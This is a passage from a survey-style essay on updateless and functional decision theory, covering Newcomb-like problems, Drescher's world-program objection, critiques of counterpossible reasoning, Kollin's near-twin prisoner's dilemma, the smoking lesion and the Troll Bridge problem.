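They explain the difference with graphs. If the prediction depends on the decision, and the decision depends on what the agent sees of the prediction, the arrows form a loop, which their models don't allow. If the prediction depends on the decision rule instead, there is no loop, because the rule doesn't depend on what the agent sees. Dai's world program for counterfactual mugging already meets this condition, since Omega predicts what S returns on the input "heads".

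A problem can be well defined and still have no good solution. Yudkowsky described one in which an agent must pick red or green after learning that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and died. Whichever colour the agent picks, it can infer that the other was right. Dai could easily write a version of this as a world program and find the best policy, but the agent dies under that policy too.

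### Whether a seen fact should count

Critics of updateless theories think an agent should use what it knows. In their view, an agent that can see the million already in the box gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that, with advance notice, even CDT and EDT agents would precommit to taking one box. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that this would raise the agents' expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

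Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from average winnings. FDT agents almost always find the million, while CDT and EDT agents almost never do. But the average depends on which agents one counts. Of 1,000 agents who would take one box, about 990 find box B full and leave with $1,000,000. Of 1,000 who would take both, about 10 find it full and leave with $1,001,000. Agents who would take one box therefore do far better on average across everyone who faces the problem, but get $1,000 less among those who see a full box.

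A commenter on Drescher's post used the second comparison to defend taking both boxes in the problem with pi. The commenter argued that all the agents who see the million and take both boxes have a digit of zero, so one might as well choose to be one of them. Drescher counted all the trials instead. Neither count can settle whether the agent should update, because choosing whom to count requires first deciding whether the observation matters. The argument from precommitment is stronger, since both sides accept that the agent would have bound itself if it could. But it doesn't show that an agent that never bound itself should act as if it had.

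Ignoring an observation has much worse consequences in MacAskill's Bomb problem. In one version, an agent must take either the Left or the Right box. The Right box always contains a glitter bomb, which will take hours to clean up. Omega has put a real bomb in the Left box if it predicted that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left. Otherwise, it has left that box empty. Omega makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in the Left box.

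Published FDT and UDT both have the agent take Left and burn to death. An agent with this policy nearly always finds the Left box empty and avoids the cleaning, with a 1 in 10^24 chance of dying. An agent that would take Right almost certainly has to clean up. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless death is more than about 10^24 times as bad as the cleaning. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the FDT paper, has called this kind of recommendation "insane". The objection is serious, but it applies equally to both theories and so gives no reason to prefer either.

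### Keeping faith with one's past self

Such verdicts may be more acceptable if we read these theories as being about commitments, as in the recent proposal discussed earlier with the exploited inmate. On this reading, an agent should make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When it later pays the driver or takes the Left box, it acts out of loyalty to its past self, and it doesn't have to believe that it can change the past or that other versions of it exist. The proposal leads to the same actions as FDT, but its only claim about rationality is that the agent should make the commitment.

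This explains why someone might knowingly take the box with the bomb in it, much as people keep promises that they would now be better off breaking. Whether anyone could keep this commitment when their life was at stake is an empirical question, a point also made in the proposal. It can also be hard to work out which commitment would have been good, especially if the other player can commit too. This happens in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses.

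The proposal also has trouble with predictions that Omega made before the agent committed itself. An agent that reasons causally has no reason to extend its commitment to these predictions, because it can no longer affect them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that CDT agents would keep using CDT for any Newcomb-like problem already under way. FDT and UDT make no exception for earlier predictions. The proposed reply is that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for the exception to matter. That is plausible, but it gives an agent no reason to pay if Omega made an accurate prediction before the agent committed.

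## Which processes depend on the agent's decision

In the transparent-box problem, leaving the $1,000 behind pays only if the predictor's forecast would have been different if the agent had decided differently. A description of the boxes doesn't settle whether that is true. A UDT agent gets the answer from where its world program calls S, and an FDT agent gets it from the arrows in its graph. Whoever models the problem must still decide where to put those calls and arrows.

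### Two programs for one problem

In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher pursued his concern that Dai's program for the digit of pi assumed its own answer. He offered a different program for the ordinary transparent boxes and asked what principle ruled it out.

With an infallible predictor and no digit of pi, Dai's version comes down to this:

```
Program P
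prediction = S("full")
if prediction is "one box":
    put $1,000,000 in box B
    choice = S("full")
otherwise:
    leave box B empty
    choice = S("empty")
```

Drescher's program, P1, differs only in the line that makes the prediction:

```
prediction = S1("full")
```

S1 is a fixed program that happens to give the same output as S. Drescher also mentioned a companion program, P2, whose fixed program S2 leads to the opposite prediction. Suppose that S1 takes one box on seeing "full", that S2 takes both, and that the agent takes both whenever box B is empty. The payoffs are:

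| World program | S takes one box on "full" | S takes both on "full" |
|---|---|---|
| P: the predictor runs S | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| P1: the predictor runs S1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| P2: the predictor runs S2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever S actually returns, one of Drescher's programs has the same result as P. If S takes one box, P and P1 both pay $1,000,000. If S takes both, P and P2 both pay $1,000. Someone watching the predictor and the agent would see the same events whether P or the matching program was running.

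The programs differ in what would have happened if S had returned something else. Under P, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Under P1, it gains $1,000 by taking both, and under P2, its output on "full" makes no difference. If it doesn't know which of Drescher's programs it is in, it should take both boxes as long as P1 has any chance of being correct. A causal decision theorist reasons this way too, but here a UDT1 agent reaches the same conclusion by following its own formula.

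Drescher accepted that P was the right program but wanted to know why. He worried that UDT1 "may covertly beg the question" by starting from a program that already contained the answer. He thought that the physical layout of a problem is usually uncontroversial, but that writing S in two places adds a claim about logical dependence. That claim is easy to accept if the same physical machine does both computations. But two computations could run on different hardware, use different algorithms and give different answers on some inputs, but still match on the input that matters. Drescher saw a similar freedom in deciding which facts to give the agent as inputs and which to build into the world program.

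### Does the problem or the theory supply the answer?

Dai replied that an actual AI would start with all possible world programs and check which ones call it with the inputs it has, including all its memories. In a puzzle, those inputs would also include Omega's explanation of the rules and whatever evidence led the AI to trust Omega. Some other programs would call the AI with the same inputs, such as one in which a brain with those memories forms by chance, but Dai expected these to have very little weight.

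This explains how an agent could learn roughly what kind of problem it faces, but not how it could tell P from P1. An agent with the same memories and view of the boxes could be in either. Omega's explanation might not help, since "I ran a copy of you" describes S1 about as well as S.

Dai's theory has a partial answer, because a UDT1 agent's choice also covers any subroutine with the same outputs as S. If the agent recognised that S1 is such a subroutine, it would treat P1 like P. The remaining problem is whether the agent's mathematical intuition, M, can identify S1 as having the same outputs as S.

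Another participant thought that Drescher was blaming the theory for a gap in the problem. They argued that the world program is part of the problem's description. If two programs fit the description, a good theory should treat them alike when they give the same payout for every possible output of S; otherwise, the problem is underspecified. On this view, P1 is a different problem. Either S can differ from S1, in which case Omega has simulated somebody else, or it can't, and the world program has already fixed what S does, leaving the player no choice.

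Drescher answered that the physical structure was fully specified and only the consequences of choices the agent doesn't make were missing. Working those out is "the main thing that the decision theory itself is supposed to do", and it is also what people disagree about in Newcomb's problem. He concluded that the solution was underspecified, not the problem.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) reports a similar disagreement about FDT. An anonymous correspondent suggested that FDT might be a way to clarify ambiguous games, which ordinary game theorists would then solve correctly. Soares disagreed, because standard game theory has both players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even when they know they reason alike, while two FDT agents cooperate.

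Drescher's position seems stronger. Once someone has assigned a payoff to each possible output of S, finding the best output is routine. But a causal decision theorist and a UDT agent can agree on every physical fact about the boxes and still assign different payoffs, so a theory that takes the payoffs as given leaves out the part they disagree about.

The exchange also shows how the two styles of dependence could lead to different choices. Suppose the agent's prior rules out any mismatch between S and the predictor's fixed program. An agent that conditions on its own output, as Dai prefers, then expects $1,000,000 from taking one box, which would mean it was in P1, and $1,000 from taking both, which would mean it was in P2. An agent that intervenes on a graph with no arrow to the fixed program leaves the probabilities of P1 and P2 unchanged, so it takes both boxes.

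If that were the right graph for FDT, evidential UDT1 and published FDT would therefore disagree here. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that the graph is missing an arrow, and add it. The evidential agent doesn't need the arrow, but it would respond in the same way to any other correlation in its prior, whether or not a copy of its reasoning caused it.

### The graph that nobody can derive

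P corresponds to a graph with an arrow from the agent's output on "full" to the prediction. In the graph for P1, the arrow to the prediction comes from a separate variable for S1. Under equation (4), the agent takes one box on the first graph and two on the second, so FDT has the same gap as UDT1.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can yet derive FDT's graph from evidence the way Pearl derives causal graphs. They are also unsure whether Pearl's framework can represent subjunctive dependence satisfactorily.

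It is hard to tell which processes depend on the agent's decision, partly because experiments are of limited use. One can test whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch, but nobody can make a function return a different output on the same input. An experimenter could instead replace the agent's program before the predictor examines it and see whether the prediction changes, which would show that the prediction depends on the program. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, replacing one twin's program does not affect the other twin, so by this test the twins are independent and should defect.

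Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related alternative, in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if its actual function had a different output. Supposing that it uses a different function involves no mathematical impossibility. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. To get the right answer, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function behaved like the new one, which means supposing something false about the actual function.

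They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since it only needs to know how things like predictions would change if FDT's output changed. People already do this fairly well when they notice someone is predicting them.

The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because a mathematician who explores an unproved conjecture doesn't know whether it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smart FDT agent in Newcomb's problem to be almost certain, before it chooses, that FDT takes one box. When it considers taking both, it has to suppose something it already believes is mathematically false. Some later defenders have left the matter open. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT's verdicts, sets aside the objection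 that logical counterfactuals are undefined because its author doesn't know the research on them well enough.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Philosophers call a supposition about something impossible a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats FDT's need for a theory of counterpossibles as a separate problem from its counterintuitive verdicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition and raises three worries about it.

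His first worry is that anything follows from a contradiction. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever they can derive, including contradictions, and conclude that there isn't one. If an FDT agent reasoned this way about taking both boxes, it could derive that box B would be empty, would hold a million dollars, and would hold a round square. MacAskill (2019) reaches a similar result in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by imagining the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms and nothing of value.

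Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's degrees of belief would no longer be probabilities in the usual sense when it supposes that FDT has a different output. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic under this supposition. But arithmetic entails FDT's actual output, so the agent would be certain of some statements and not of what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic conditions on preferences and beliefs, but according to Schwarz that theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

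An agent that follows equation (4) exactly avoids the first worry. It never derives a round square, because the "do" operation only follows arrows and no arrow leads to one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, and say the scenarios need not be possible worlds. The probabilities also stay coherent as long as the graph leaves out the mathematical facts that entail FDT's output. It is less clear whether Joyce's theorem still applies to such a model. The reply also works only if the graph already has the right arrows.

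Schwarz's third worry is about whether supposing a different output in one problem should change the outputs the agent assumes in others. A hypothesis about what FDT returns is not limited to one time or place. Suppose FDT actually returns B in one problem and B′ in another. If the agent supposes that FDT returns A in the first, should it still assume B′ in the second? If not, it might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The same question arose for the guard and the inmate, whose outputs might or might not be linked, and equation (4) does not settle it.

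Schwarz's Procreation case shows how far the effects of a decision can spread under FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is worse off than a causal decision theorist would be.

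Schwarz proposes instead that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary supposition, because some possible agents do choose A. It doesn't change the father's decision, so it avoids the result in Procreation. It also seems to handle Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who had studied a different kind of agent would have made a different prediction.

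But it doesn't obviously handle the twin prisoner's dilemma. If one twin had been a different kind of agent, the other could have stayed as it was. Schwarz can accept this because he thinks the twins should defect anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares see cooperation between twins as one of the main attractions of FDT, so they have a reason to prefer the impossible supposition.

Soares argues that other decision theories rely on impossibilities, as FDT does. A deterministic algorithm considers several actions but will take only one, so all the other scenarios it considers are inconsistent with a full description of the algorithm. For Soares, the important question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when causal decision theorists consider taking one box, they imagine a world in which the agent's decision function also returns "one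 box". An agent with a different decision function is possible, even if the actual agent's function could not have returned anything else.

### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the first does not. If "–" means negative in the foreign country, the second calculator computes a sum and then reverses its sign. If "–" means positive there, both calculators do the same thing in different notation. He thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their displays.

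If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, an FDT agent should take one box under one reading and both under another. MacAskill adds that most accounts of computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the steps of FDT under a suitable reading, and an agent considering a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too. He concludes that FDT is more "a promissory note" than a new theory without an account of its counterfactuals.

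The calculators are a weak example because, as one reader pointed out, the foreign calculator depends on addition under either reading. If 2 + 2 were 5, the first calculator would show 5 and the second would show –5. In a graph, an arrow would run from the sum to each display, and one arrow would reverse the sign. An FDT agent only needs to know how each display would change, not whether the calculators count as running the same algorithm. Dai's theory allows for this too.

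The example of the economy is harder to answer, because a sufficiently contrived reading can link almost any two processes. Demski called this a big challenge for FDT and agreed that a successful account must not count every process as running every algorithm. But he thought he needed facts about computation for other purposes too. For example, someone who thinks suffering depends on which computation a brain performs already believes such facts exist. He also compared logical counterfactuals to a Bayesian's prior, which is also subjective, though he admitted that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

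Demski also pointed to simplified models that avoid the problem. In one, called modal UDT, the agent's possible worlds come from what it can and cannot prove, so its options are well defined even though it will take only one of them. UDT is also clear for a single player in a game written out as a tree, with every decision and chance event marked, because the tree shows where the player's policy applies. As Demski said, this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about mathematics.

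A more practical reply to the economy example is to count a link only if the agent could find it, test it and use it. An agent might feed the same inputs to itself and to a suspected copy, looking for an input on which they differ. If it found no usable link, it would reason causally. Nobody has proposed a usable link between FDT and the economy, so the agent could ignore that one. One drawback is that two agents in the same situation might choose differently because one was better at finding links. Another is that a real copy would have no effect on the agent's choice if it was hard to recognise.

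### Which of the twin's options is the same as one's own

Even with an exact copy, an agent needs to know which of the copy's options corresponds to its own. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* shows this with two games. (Superrational players assume that anyone who reasons exactly as they do will reach the same decision.)

In the penny correlation game, an agent and its exact copy each choose heads or tails. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. The agent knows that its copy will make the same choice, picks heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and wins. In the anti-correlation game, each gets 1 only if they choose different sides. The best the agent can do is toss a coin. If each independently chooses heads with probability p, they choose different sides with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If both get the same random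 results, they always lose.

In classical game theory these are the same game, because swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for one player turns one into the other, and the names of the options don't affect the analysis. But superrational players always win one game and win the other at most half the time. The post concludes that their reasoning is correct in both games, and that people should stop expecting theories of this kind to yield a neater game theory than the classical one.

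A commenter objected that the games are equivalent only if one ignores which option is which. The post's author replied that this explains nothing, because if the right move in a prisoner's dilemma depended on sunspots, one could equally say that games with different sunspots are not equivalent.

It matters what happens to each output after it leaves the decision procedure. The names themselves can't matter, because renaming the copy's options on paper doesn't change what the copy does. Suppose the experimenter secretly turns over the second player's coin before comparing it with the first. The players can now win the anti-correlation game every time by both choosing heads. A world program for this version would call S twice and reverse the second result. An FDT graph would reverse it with an arrow like the one for the foreign calculator. Given either the program or the graph, the agent knows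 which of its copy's choices goes with each of its own.

The anti-correlation game resembles Dai's coordination game, except that the copies have no numbers to tell them apart. With only one observation, UDT1.1 and policy FDT do no better than UDT1 and published FDT. A commenter who works on distributed computing noted that the field treats reaching agreement and breaking symmetry as different problems, and that separate sources of randomness can solve the second. If the copies can communicate, each can toss a coin ten times, read the results as a binary number, and send that number to the other. The copy with the lower number plays heads and the other plays tails. If they tie, which happens once in 1,024 attempts on average, each can toss a coin to choose. The numbers give the copies different observations, as in Dai's game. If their coins always landed the same way, communicating wouldn't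 help, because each copy would receive the same message it sent.

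## Agents that are similar but not identical

Exact copies are rare. Two people who reason alike, or two programs with the same basic design, usually differ in many small ways. When an updateless agent plays against someone similar but not identical, its choice can depend on whether it intervenes on its policy or conditions on it when it considers deciding differently.

### Two ways to write an updateless theory

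An updateless agent that chooses a policy uses its prior to work out how much utility to expect under each policy π. There are two formulas it could use:

evidential version: E(V | POLICY = π)

causal version: E(V | do(POLICY = π))

The variable POLICY represents what the agent's procedure returns on every input. Conditioning on POLICY and intervening on it can give different results when the policy and another player's action have a common source, because only conditioning takes account of the resulting correlation.

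The arrows here include logical dependence, so the causal version is policy FDT rather than the updateless CDT of MacDermott and colleagues, which uses only physical causes. They regard the evidential version as "probably an adequate substitute for FDT", because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined.

UDT is usually closer to the evidential version. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write both UDT1 and UDT1.1 as conditional expectations under the prior, and describe UDT as avoiding causal notions. Dai also prefers conditioning, and the probabilities that the agent assigns for each output in *Towards a New Decision Theory* read naturally as conditional ones. But the post also describes the agent tracing the "consequences" of returning one output instead of another through each program that calls it, which sounds more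 like intervening.

The evidential version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares left undeveloped appears in their ninth footnote. Under it, an agent would pick the action a that maximises

E(V | FDT(P, x) = a).

The statement "FDT(P, x) = a" is true for at most one action a, so to evaluate the others the agent would have to condition on mathematical falsehoods. Demski and colleagues treat the agent's policy as a symbol in the agent's own language, so that the condition means roughly "I do a". If the agent doesn't yet know its policy, that statement is neither a contradiction nor a tautology. But an agent that has proved it will cooperate assigns defecting a probability of zero, so it can no longer condition on defecting.

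The agent also needs to condition on the right statement. Suppose it evaluates a policy for the transparent boxes by changing only the probability of each action given each observation. To consider leaving the $1,000, it sets to 1 the probability that it takes one box given that it sees the million. As *The Happy Dance Problem* points out, this doesn't make the million more likely to appear, so the agent takes both boxes. It should instead condition on a statement about what its code would do on seeing the million, since that is what the predictor forecasts.

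### Two approximations of one theory

Sylvester Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that the causal version fails in an ordinary case. Real agents don't compute either formula exactly. They might estimate expected utility from random samples, approximate their prior, or use rules of thumb when there are too many plans to compare. Two agents trying to follow the same ideal theory will probably take different shortcuts.

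In Kollin's model, each agent has some probability of doing what the ideal theory recommends, and the agents err independently. The graph has a variable for the ideal theory's answer, with an arrow to each of the two players' outputs and no arrow between the outputs.

Suppose that two such near-twins play the twin prisoner's dilemma for its original payoffs ($1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect). If the agent expects the other player to match its choice with probability q, conditioning gives

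cooperate: 1,000,000q

defect: 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

Cooperating is better when q is above 0.5005. An agent that intervenes on its own output cuts the arrow to it from the ideal theory. In the agent's calculation, the other player then cooperates with the same probability whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth $1,000 more at every q. Two agents that reason this way both defect and get $1,000 each.

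MacDermott and colleagues draw a graph of the same shape to show how a causal decision theorist sees an exact twin. The shared source code is the common source. For a functional decision theorist, they draw an arrow from the agent's policy to its twin's. If Kollin is right, there is no such arrow between near-twins, so FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

Conditioning on one's own action favors cooperating in this game even when the players are only slightly similar. Suppose the agent initially thinks that the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either action, and that each player follows it 90% of the time. The players then choose the same action with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so cooperating has an expected value of $820,000 and defecting $181,000. Cooperating is still better if each player follows the ideal theory only 52% of the time.

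But the agent's own choice is evidence about the other player only while the agent is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. Kollin notes that the argument requires no "screening off", which happens when the agent already knows the common source. Suppose the accuracy is still 90%, but the agent is 99.9% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. Its own cooperation then raises the chance that the other player cooperates by about 0.7 percentage points. This is worth about $7,050, so the agent should still give up the extra $1,000. If it is 99.99% sure, the gain is only about $710, so it should defect. An agent could easily become this sure about such a simple game, so conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation between near-twins.

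Kollin also concedes that a weak agent might overlook the correlation altogether. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and considering only causal effects is often a good shortcut. A poor approximation of the evidential version may therefore behave much like the causal one.

Earlier presentations of FDT did not treat small differences between agents as a serious problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expected agents with limited computing power to have much the same strengths and weaknesses as ideal ones. Soares and Levinstein described the twin as running "(a close approximation of)" the agent's algorithm. Kollin found no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough.

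### Can the causal version cooperate?

The other player might happen to use exactly the same approximation, in which case intervening on the shared output changes both players' actions. If the probability of this is s, cooperating in the twin dilemma is better in expectation by 1,000,000s − 1,000. Kollin accepts this in principle but thinks s would be too small to favor cooperating, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference separates the outputs.

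How small is too small depends on the payoffs. Compare the twin dilemma with a milder game, in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0:

| Game | Conditioning: chance of matching needed to cooperate | Intervening: chance of an identical procedure needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | More than 50.05% | More than 0.1% |
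| Milder game | More than 75% | More than 50% |

If both agents had the same designer, a causal agent could plausibly assign a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other agent uses the same procedure as it does. It would rarely have grounds to assign the 50% chance that the milder game requires.

Where the errors enter also matters. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem, the predictor's errors are downstream of the agent's output, so intervening on that output still changes the prediction in 99% of cases. Similarly, if the other player copied the agent's answers with a few mistakes, the agent could cooperate under the causal version. The copier could not use the same reasoning, because nothing it does changes the agent's answers.

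Kollin considers whether both players might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases and approximate it only in hard ones. If both compute the ideal answer to a standard prisoner's dilemma, they share a variable for that part of the theory. Kollin objects that the players would have to divide easy cases from hard ones in exactly the same way, which is unlikely if one has more computing power.

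This requirement seems too strict. It arises because Kollin treats each part of the theory as one large table of answers, so changing a single entry makes it a different table. Only one entry matters for the dilemma at hand. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai counts a subroutine that matches S on only some inputs as logically related to S. Equation (4) also intervenes on one output at a time, but its variable, FDT(P, G, x), includes the agent's beliefs and graph in its name. Two agents with slightly different beliefs therefore have different variables, even if neither makes any errors. Someone would still have to justify an arrow between those variables.

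Agents might also settle on a natural convention for approximating the theory. Kollin thinks this helps the evidential version more. Even a rough convention makes the players more likely to match, which is enough for conditioning. Intervening requires a convention so precise that both players run the same computation, and the player with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to follow it.

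Another suggestion is that each agent treat the ideal theory's answer as the variable it controls, since both players' outputs depend on that answer. If the other player follows the ideal theory with probability r, the agent's calculation is the same as for conditioning, with r in place of q. The agent therefore cooperates when r is above 0.5005.

Kollin doubts that this works. If only one player reasons this way, the other sees that its own output has no effect on the ideal theory, and defects. If both do, each imagines being the ideal agent and expects its opponent to cooperate because the opponent imagines the same. Each therefore defects. This last step contradicts the suggestion by assuming that an agent may hold its opponent's cooperation fixed while changing the ideal answer. But Kollin also objects, more simply, that the agent doesn't actually control the ideal theory. If it is only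 pretending to, it isn't clear why it shouldn't defect.

A commenter thought the post took the supposed rules for logical variables too seriously. On this view, an agent adds such variables to its model because they help it predict what happens when it decides, and different agents may use different models. An agent could then use one variable for what similar reasoners do in this dilemma. The theory would then recommend cooperation after all, but its recommendation would depend on the choice of graph, and the causal version would still need a reason for including this correlation and not others.

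Two developers might build approximations by giving their AIs a few simple principles, rather than an ideal theory, and letting them improve from there. Small initial differences could then grow, and the AIs' choices might be only weakly correlated by the time they met. Kollin accepts that even the evidential version might then fail to produce cooperation, but does not see this as favouring the causal version.

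The argument seems right about the causal version when its graph contains only a common source, but this may not count against the theory. Kollin knows of no neutral test of which theory performs better, and assumes that a reasonable agent should cooperate with a similar opponent. Someone who thinks cooperation makes sense only with an exact copy could accept the whole argument and keep the causal version.

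### A psychologist instead of a simulator

Newcomb's problem raises the same question, because a predictor can be accurate without running the agent's procedure. Kollin distinguishes a perfect simulation, which is like an exact twin, from the judgement of a very good psychologist. If the psychologist makes her forecast using a different procedure from the agent's, an agent using the causal version may take both boxes.

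Suppose the predictor is correct 99% of the time, using a questionnaire about the agent's childhood. The agent's upbringing influences both its answers and its way of deciding, but the forecast doesn't depend on the decision. An agent that intervenes on its decision leaves the chance of a full box unchanged, so it takes both boxes. An agent that conditions on its decision takes only one, because its choice is still strong evidence about the forecast.

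Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper instead of a perfect simulation, as long as these accurately represent the agent's decision function. Kollin likewise thinks the causal version leads to one-boxing if the predictor approximates this particular agent, errors included, because her forecast then depends on the agent's own procedure. A psychologist who has studied how the agent reasons could qualify, but one who has only read the questionnaire would not. The problem as usually stated mentions only the predictor's record of success, which doesn't show which kind she is.

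### The smoking lesion

In the questionnaire case, the causal version gives up a likely million. Its defenders can point to another common-source problem where conditioning seems to give the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. Everyone else has a 1% chance. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000, and cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

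If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, an agent that conditions on its decision estimates a 20.6% chance of avoiding cancer if it smokes and 79.4% if it refrains. It refrains because it values smoking at $207,000 and refraining at $794,000. An agent that intervenes on its decision leaves the chance of having the lesion unchanged, so it smokes for the extra $1,000. Most people think the agent should smoke, since refraining doesn't protect anyone from cancer.

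The graph for the smoking lesion problem has the same shape as the one for near-twins, with the lesion in place of the ideal theory. An agent that considers only this shape must either smoke and defect or refrain and cooperate. Anyone who wants to smoke but also cooperate with a near-twin must find some other difference between the two cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the smoking lesion from Newcomb's predictor because the predictor reasons about the agent's behaviour. They also say that a CDT agent would bind itself in advance to take one box but would refuse to bind itself not to smoke. Neither point explains why an agent should cooperate with a near-twin. A near-twin need not reason about the agent, and a CDT agent has no reason to bind itself to cooperate, because that wouldn't change what the other player does. The same is true of an exact twin in another room, so the test of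 whether a CDT agent would bind itself cannot explain why FDT leads to cooperation there either.

Defenders of conditioning often answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices its own craving already has the relevant evidence. Smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so it may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this version of EDT smokes, but point out that it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence also threatens cooperation between near-twins, because an agent that is almost certain what the ideal theory recommends is in the same position as a smoker who has noticed the craving.

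Kollin is not persuaded by the smoking lesion as an objection to conditioning, because either the tickle defence applies and the agent should smoke, or the lesion determines what the agent does and it has no real choice. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* makes a similar point about UDT. If the lesion makes an agent smoke without changing its utility function, the lesion must have partly determined the agent's source code, but in Dai's theory the decision-maker is supposed to control that code.

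### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, gives a problem that doesn't rely on an outside influence like the lesion. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I cross, I get 10" and takes the action with the best proved result. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe.

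The agent nevertheless proves that crossing would be disastrous:

1. Suppose that PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Given how the agent works, it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing yields a better result, such as 10.
3. PA would then prove that the agent gets both −10 and 10, so PA would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and the agent would indeed get −10.
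5. So if PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", that statement is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a statement is true provided PA can prove it, then PA proves the statement outright.
7. The agent therefore proves that crossing yields −10, and stays off the bridge.

Staying off the bridge is defensible for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded if it had crossed.

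The version with probabilities is more troubling. The agent takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, but it can't condition on an action to which it gives probability zero. A "chicken rule" prevents this problem by having the agent immediately take any action it is certain it won't take. If the agent crosses because of this rule, the troll blows up the bridge.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to maximize expected utility, so it must have followed the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent again becomes certain that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, because it assigns zero probability to gaining 10. An agent that learns from experience could cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross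 again.

This closely parallels the smoking case, because a fault in the agent's reasoning would both lead it to cross and destroy the bridge. An agent that conditions on crossing therefore treats it as evidence of the fault. An agent that intervenes on its decision leaves the probability of a fault, ε, unchanged. It values crossing at 10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε, so it crosses whenever ε is below 1/2.

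Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. One argued roughly that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski came to accept that this might be reasonable for the agent that needs proofs, but not for the one that can take a calculated risk.

Demski compared the mistake to a chess player who sees that risking the queen leads to checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players risk their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. After some argument, Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one. But he still thought the reasoning was circular if the move looks bad only because the player expects bad moves to follow.

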